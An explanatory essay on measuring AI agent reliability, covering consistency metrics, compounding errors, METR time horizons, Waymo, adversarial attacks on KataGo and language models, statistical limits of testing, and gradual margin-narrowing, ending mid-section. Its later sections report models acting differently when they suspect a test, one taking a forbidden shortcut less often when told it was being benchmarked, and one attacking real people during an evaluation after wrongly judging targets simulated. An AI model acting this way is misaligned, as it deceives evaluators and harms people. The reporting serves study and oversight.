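Bridge engineers took decades to thin a cautious design into a dangerous one, but AI developers release more capable models every few months, and people soon give them harder work. Much of this work now goes to *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by browsing the web, running code or changing a database. Developers usually report the share of test tasks that an agent completes. This average has risen quickly, but it doesn't show whether an agent that succeeded today would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or how much damage the agent does when it fails.

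### Fifteen models and five attempts at each task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers, issues refunds and changes bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

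Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, altered the format of the data, and gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing. They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, and used another language model to check the record of its actions for broken rules.

| Quality | What the researchers measured | Results for recent models |
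|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after a change of wording or format, or when a tool fails | Most cope well with failing tools, but many still stumble over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence is more accurate on average, but is not always better at separating successes from failures |
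| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | Clearly fewer violations |

The overall score, which averages the first three qualities, rose only a little over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest the difference may be due to the airline tasks being more structured and leaving fewer ways to go wrong. They kept safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average.

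For each task, they calculated the consistency of the outcome as

consistency = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

and then averaged over all tasks. Imagine two agents that both succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance at every task and scores 0.04. An employer can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but with the second, the same customer might get a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday.

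Predictability also needs two measures. An agent is *calibrated* if it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated than older ones. But an agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. For that, a supervisor needs the agent to report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Models have generally improved at this on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

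Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more from one attempt to the next. Some of the difference could also come from the consistency formula, which gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts must score at least 0.64, however its successes are spread across tasks, while one that succeeds in half of them can score anything from 0 to 1. A model's consistency score can therefore fall simply because its success rate has risen from very low to moderate.

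The study has other limits. It covered only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and each model ran inside only one set of supporting software. The language model that judged the agents' safety can make mistakes. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. Five attempts at a task have a 95% chance of missing a lapse that happens once in 100 attempts.

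An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could object that making agents more capable will eventually make them reliable too. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant to current ones, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks and move on to harder tasks as they improve. The objection is stronger for nearly perfect agents, since by the formula above, an agent that succeeds in 99% of its attempts must have a consistency of at least 0.96. But if that agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, it still gets ten wrong, and a consistency of 0.96 does not show whether those ten customers are owed a few dollars or have had their personal data sent to a stranger.

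### How much of the error is scatter?

An inconsistent agent and a consistently wrong one need different remedies. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of error by splitting the average squared error into bias² and scatter², which statisticians call *variance*, as in the example of the drivers on the mountain road. They asked a model the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and calculated the share of its total error that came from variance, which they call *error-incoherence*. This share would be 6% for the veteran in the unfamiliar wide car and 100% for the unbiased novice.

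On a programming task, a test of the finished code scores 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. The table compares an older model, whose code passes a test in two of ten attempts, with a newer model, whose code passes in nine.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Bias² (squared distance from 1) | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 0.80 | 0.10 |
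| Variance as a share of the error | 20% | 90% |

The newer model makes an eighth as many errors as the older one and has less variance, but variance makes up far more of its remaining error. So variance can become a larger share of a model's error even as the model gets more reliable, if its bias falls faster than its variance, as it did for the people learning to send a puck to a target.

The clearest finding is that the share of variance rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Today's models usually reason in writing before they answer, and Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the length of that reasoning. The rise appeared on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Questions that take longer are usually harder, and models fail them more often. In the pass-or-fail arithmetic above, more failures would tend to lower the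 share of variance, so that arithmetic can't easily explain the rise.

Difficulty is also only part of the explanation. Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up considerably more of their error. By contrast, giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning improved accuracy and, for most models, slightly reduced the share of variance. A model that reasons at length on a question it would normally answer quickly may be having difficulty, whereas one with a larger allowance can use it to check its work.

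The effect of scale depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of the error as the models grew. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of various sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. The larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

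Variance is easier to remove than bias if an agent can try again. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it, but the bias did not change. Radiotherapy benefits from the same averaging over many sessions. But an agent can't average away an error in an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

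All the models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are several generations newer. The trends may still run in the same direction, but the figures are not a reliable description of current systems. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear correct answers, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal an error in the goal itself. The researchers acknowledge that bias could dominate when developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective.

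### Small errors over long tasks

Scatter matters more as tasks get longer, because an agent has more chances to go wrong. If every step must succeed, and errors at different steps are independent and never corrected, the chance of finishing the task is the chance of success at one step raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will then complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

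| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent must make a tenth as many errors per step to be equally reliable on a task ten times as long. If its employer lengthens its tasks as fast as its errors become rarer, its failure rate per task will stay the same even as it becomes more skilled.

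Real agents can do better than the rates in the table because they notice many of their own mistakes. If the agent with an error rate of 1% catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps go permanently wrong, and it completes 90% of the tasks with 100 steps. This works only if the agent notices the error in time and the action can be reversed.

Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate also averages 1% per step, but it completes 99% of its tasks. Evaluators therefore have to test an agent on long tasks, because its average error rate per step is not enough to predict how it will perform on them.

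### From two hours to a working week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs the best-known tests of this kind. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length, in the person's time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

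Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months.

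The exact lengths are uncertain, because few people have attempted such long tasks and most of the human times are estimates. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. The doubling time is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

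Success half the time is a low standard for most work, and horizons shrink quickly when the standard rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. If GPT-5 had made independent errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. It was shorter because some short tasks are also hard for the model. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore not have fixed many of its failures.

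METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Rough estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The middle column below assumes a constant rate of independent errors. The last column uses the type of curve that METR fits to its data, drawn through both of GPT-5's published horizons.

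| Chance of success | Length of task with a constant error rate | Length of task with METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

The two curves agree at 50% and differ fourfold at 99%. Even the last column may be wrong, because METR's type of curve fits the data poorly for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Within that range, giving an agent shorter tasks would hardly make it more reliable.

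METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the 80% horizon has done so. If that is right, AI systems become more reliable at any given task as they become more capable. Suppose a newer model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a success curve of the same shape as GPT-5's. It would fail at about 2.4% of the 25-minute tasks, where GPT-5 failed at 20%, but it would fail at 20% of tasks that take a person about seven hours. An employer who gave it those longer tasks would have a far more productive agent that failed at the same share of its tasks and lost more work with each failure.

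### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Most of METR's tasks have results that a computer can check, but everyday work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform at research inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs those models.

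Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam argues that tests with clear-cut answers select the kind of work that AI does best.

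The gap is probably real, but its size depends on which tasks employees assign. If 15% of those tasks were impossible, because the idea was unworkable or the instructions were incomplete, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. A few impossible tasks hardly affect a 50% horizon, but they can drastically shorten an 80% horizon, and there might be no 90% horizon.

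METR's own results also show that models perform worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model on thousands of automatically marked programming problems, but it is much harder to reward a good choice of research question. Models are improving at such work too. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

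Very capable models still make some elementary mistakes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had managed before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Precise execution does not help an agent that has misread its instructions, just as it did not help the pilot who shut down the wrong engine.

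### Driverless cars in the city and on the freeway

Driverless cars have a longer record in public than any AI agent, and their errors can injure people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, and the result covers injuries rather than deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably even over this distance. Still, it is strong evidence that an AI system can be more reliable than people at a difficult task in the real world.

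On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

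The two facts are compatible, because the average comes mostly from ordinary driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on slower streets, and construction closures make up a tiny part of any route. A car can handle closures badly without changing its overall crash rate much. Mishandling a closure is also more dangerous on a freeway, where traffic moves much faster and workers may be standing in the closed lanes.

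The cars' errors are also less independent than those of human drivers. Out of 100 human drivers who reach a certain type of closure, about one might misread it and drive in. A fleet of 100 cars with the same software might pass through 99 types of closure without trouble and then all drive into the hundredth. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the fleet's mistakes all happen at one place, perhaps within an hour. The consistency that Rabanser and colleagues look for in an agent makes this worse, because a perfectly consistent fleet repeats its mistake every time.

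Shared software has an advantage too. Each human driver has to learn about confusing closures separately, whereas engineers who understand a fault can correct it in every car. Until they do, the company can keep the cars away from the conditions in which they fail, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on the freeways but continued in the cities. This reduces exposure to the harder task and keeps the benefit of skill on the easier one.

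### When somebody looks for the worst case

The calculations so far assume that difficult situations, such as a construction closure, turn up by chance, so a rare weakness causes rare failures. An *adversary*, someone who wants the system to fail, searches for the weakness and uses it repeatedly. If an agent fails on one request in a million and receives 1,000 ordinary requests a day, it will fail about once in three years. An adversary who finds the right request can make it fail every time. The agent's low average scatter then gives no protection, because the adversary chooses requests from the far tail of the distribution instead of drawing them at random from the whole.

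The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker won by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged. A human player who learned the method also beat KataGo without a computer's help during the game.

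KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but such a strong opponent had no reason to create the positions that the attack exploited. Its record against good opponents therefore gave almost no warning of this weakness. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack less effective but did not remove the weakness.

Its developers and others then tried to repair it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the improved program. Go should be an easy case for defenders, because the rules are fixed, the moves are few and the program is far stronger than any person.

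Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) tested whether larger models resist attacks better. Without training on attacks, larger models were not consistently more resistant. They needed fewer examples to learn from such training, but attackers still succeeded more often when they used more computing power. At the sizes tested, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders, although the trends suggested that this might eventually reverse for very large models trained on attacks.

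Longer reasoning gives more encouraging results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reported that many attacks succeeded less often as models used more computation for reasoning, in some cases almost never, even though the models had not been specifically trained against those attacks. The improvement was weaker when the rule a model had to follow could reasonably be read in more than one way, since more reasoning doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Some attacks also worked by making the model reason less or reason unproductively.

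Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller public models, but only when the reasoning was hidden. If an attacker could see it, more reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step gave the attacker another chance to find something useful. An agent that acts as it reasons may have a similar problem, since an action it takes midway can do harm even if its final answer is safe.

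The choice of test matters at least as much as the size of the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers had mainly tested these defences against fixed collections of known attacks, and had reported that attacks on most of them almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke through most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

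These experiments are from 2025, and the newest models may resist the same attacks much better. But a good result against last year's attacks, like KataGo's record against strong players, measures performance against opponents who were not trying to exploit that particular system. An attacker can study the new defence before choosing an attack. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so even an agent that scores well on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety may have a weakness that an attacker can exploit every time.

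## How can anyone tell that an agent is skilled enough for a narrower margin?

A clean record can mislead because it is too short, even when nobody is searching for a weakness the way KataGo's attackers did. The failures that matter most are often so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to produce any.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

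(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. To find the highest rate that remains, they set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the *rule of three*:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that. Rabanser and colleagues used five attempts per task. By the exact formula, at the same confidence level, an agent that succeeds in all five could still fail as often as 45% of the time.

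Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 attempts, half the allowed rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. The tester can allow one failure, but then needs about 4,700 attempts to support the same claim.

The rule also requires that the attempts resemble the work the agent will do later. A driver's 3,000 trips on dry summer roads are little evidence of how well they drive on ice. If an AI agent always responds to the same request in the same way, repeating that request 3,000 times is no more informative than making it once.

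### Failures too rare to count

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate for American drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

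It takes much longer to show that the cars are somewhat better than people. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive about 6 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference. Over that distance, there would be about 68 deaths at the human rate and 54 at the cars' rate, and a smaller gap could easily be luck. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

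Waymo's cars had driven about 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, so a large fleet can cover such distances once it is in service. But the company has kept changing its software and adding new roads. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software researcher Lorenzo Strigini as pointing out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. On a strict reading, the count of miles starts again after every update.

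Aviation sets an even more demanding target. For some airliner equipment, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the target is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But certification guidelines set no such numerical target for software errors, because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, also concludes that statistical testing cannot do this.

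Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working after a clean test. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, they derive

chance of lasting another t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the length of the test. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. An observer who is confident of the billion hours after such a short test must have been confident before it began.

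Correcting each fault as it appears does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control program:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most troublesome faults early, and the rest take longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. Each correction may also introduce a new fault.

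When software has not been shown to be reliable enough for a narrow margin, one option is to require less of it and keep the margin in other safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plant then needs separate safety equipment to make up the difference. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also argues that software may need less reliability if other safeguards can stop a failure from becoming an accident.

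### What can stand in for failures?

Evaluators can learn more from each attempt if they record how close it came to the limit. Suppose the veteran on the mountain road makes 3,000 trips with a margin of one metre and never goes over the edge. By the rule of three, her chance of an accident is below 1 in 1,000 per trip. But instruments in the car show that her wheels twice drifted more than 33 centimetres towards the edge. With a margin of 33 centimetres, the same driving would have caused two accidents, and her accident rate at that margin could plausibly be as high as 1 in 480 trips. Evaluators who counted only accidents would have missed these *near misses*, because the wide margin prevented any harm.

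This method assumes that the driver will behave the same way when she has less room. She might concentrate harder near the edge and have fewer lapses, or become tense and steer too sharply. If she learned to correct drifts slowly with a metre to spare, she may not be quick enough with a third of a metre. The method also requires an accurate instrument and a correctly placed limit. The flow meters at Byron, for example, gave detailed readings that were wrong in the same direction.

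Near misses that people report themselves are less dependable. More reports may mean more danger, or only that staff have become less afraid of blame. Counting near misses is also useful only if near misses have the same causes as accidents. A fleet of driverless cars can collect statistics on minor crashes much faster than on deaths, but a drop in scrapes in traffic does not necessarily mean the cars are better at avoiding a pedestrian on a dark road.

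Engineers can also test the parts of a system and calculate the reliability of the whole. This works well for wear in mechanical and electronic parts, but it assumes that the designer has understood how the parts interact, and it can be badly wrong about backups. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on 1 input in a million. But if all the failures occur on the 1% of inputs that are difficult, and each version fails on a random tenth of those, both fail together on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, separately written versions did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

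A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, including those that no tester would think of. But it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Bridge engineers guard against a faulty model by adding strength. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programmers often can't do this, because a program usually fails on a particular combination of events rather than from too great a load.

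A good track record for the method that produced an agent is also weak evidence. If a developer's last ten products all met a standard, and an observer has no other reason to trust or doubt the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

A *safety case* brings such evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each, so that a reviewer can challenge any step. The argument fails if they have overlooked a danger or have already decided on the answer. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because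 it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire.

### The regulator paradox

The more skilled an agent is, the harder it is to notice its skill declining. If an agent that fails at 1 task in 100 starts failing twice as often, its failures over 1,000 tasks rise from about 10 to about 20, and a manager will probably notice. If a better agent's failure rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, it still has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

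The computer scientist Gerald Weinberg called this the *fundamental regulator paradox*. A regulator, in his sense, is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat, a driver or a control-room crew. Its job is to remove variation, but that variation is also the evidence of how well it is working, so the better it works, the less evidence there is.

If the mountain road gradually freezes, the novice soon feels the car responding less than it should, because he corrects his steering all the time. The veteran hardly moves the wheel on a straight stretch, so he may not discover the ice until the next bend.

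The paradox is weaker if someone watches the effort as well as the result. A house can stay at 20 degrees while its heating bill doubles because a window no longer closes. The operators of California's grid could likewise count the reserves they had left. Watching effort doesn't help when success requires no visible effort, or when the agent lacks a skill it has not needed for years.

People can also create variation on purpose. The veteran can brake gently on a straight stretch to test the grip. Control engineers add small test signals to a steady system and measure its response. Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon, so some X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary luggage, and supervisors count how many the staff find. In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately break part of a system, such as by shutting down a server, to check that the backup takes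 over, and a hundred such tests can reveal more about the backup than years when it wasn't needed.

These methods restore only part of the missing information. They test failures somebody has imagined, and people in a drill may not behave as they would in a real emergency. Simulations avoid the danger of a live test but leave out whatever the programmers did not know. Fault injection in a working system uses up some of its margin, so it is best done before anyone narrows that margin.

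### Models that suspect a test

The X-ray test measures ordinary vigilance only if staff can't distinguish the inserted images from real weapons. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because recent models often suspect that a situation is artificial. In 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the wider decline in models' transparency. It was published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release.

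A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge in Anthropic's own audit connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

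In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could cheat on. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told in an added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work.

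Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests at OpenAI with the same models in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring substantially improved its results, while telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test it would have passed without guessing.

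The rule of three assumes that tests resemble real use, so this problem can remove most of the value of a clean record. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them, and its behaviour in those cases doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 120 tests then count, and they support a failure rate below 1 in 40 instead of below 1 in 1,000. This calculation is pessimistic, because the model might have the same suspicions in real use, or its suspicions might not change its behaviour.

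Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repetitions, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. A model that wrongly dismisses its targets as simulated in a test could do the same in use.

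No single method avoids the difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people look for bad behaviour. Records from real use are the most natural evidence, but mistakes in real use have real consequences, and monitors may miss some of those mistakes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

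### Narrowing a margin in steps

If no test can show in advance that an agent is skilled enough, it is safest to narrow the margin gradually and keep measuring. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers outside software often build trust this way. Each new design differs only slightly from a proven one and stays in service long enough to produce its own track record. They warn that even a small change can have unexpected effects, as when strengthening one part of a structure shifts the strain to a part that can't bear it.

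The veteran's employer could apply the same idea to her margin. Suppose the employer will accept an accident on at most 1 trip in 1,000, and instruments record her largest drift towards the edge on each trip.

| Current margin | Warning level | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 80 cm | 3,000 trips with no drift beyond 80 cm |
| 80 cm | 65 cm | 3,000 trips with no drift beyond 65 cm |
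| 65 cm | 55 cm | 3,000 trips with no drift beyond 55 cm |

The warning level at each stage is the margin she would have at the next, so she has to show that she can stay within the narrower margin while she still has the wider one. The cuts get smaller because a cut of the same size adds more danger when less room remains. Even if she never drifts more than 40 centimetres in the first 3,000 trips, her margin shrinks only to 80 centimetres, because nobody yet knows whether she will drive the same way closer to the edge.

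If she drifts past the warning level, her margin returns to that of the previous stage (or stays at 100 centimetres if she is still on the first) until someone has found the cause. Suppose she nods off during the second stage and drifts 70 centimetres. Her margin is 80, so she stays on the road and the employer learns about the lapse without an accident. But if she nods off only once in 10,000 trips, there is a 74% chance that she will complete the second stage without a lapse, and the next lapse will take her over the edge when her margin is only 65 centimetres. One lapse in 10,000 trips is within the employer's standard. An employer who finds that rate unacceptable needs longer stages or a wider final margin.

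Each stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear. At 2,000 trips a year, the veteran needs 18 months for a stage, but a hospital that thins its radiotherapy margins may have to wait five years to see whether more cancers return. The employer should not give the veteran harder roads or more trips during a stage, because the record would mix the effects of several changes. Someone other than the driver should regularly check the instruments by an independent method, since a biased sensor would make every stage look safe.

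The employer has to write down the condition for widening the margin before the first step. After a warning, people who have come to rely on the narrower margin can find a reason to treat it as an exception. NASA's managers, for example, accepted one damaged O-ring after another. The condition should also cover changes that produce no warning. If the veteran gets a new car, the sensors stop working or the road surface changes, her margin goes back to one metre, because her record comes from the old conditions.

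## Should a more capable AI be given less room for error?

In its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best aligned it had released, meaning that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. Anthropic also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic compared the model to a mountaineering guide to explain how both could be true. People hire a careful, seasoned guide for harder climbs, and she can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of the mountain. The added danger can outweigh her extra care, so she may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does.

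### When scope outweighs care

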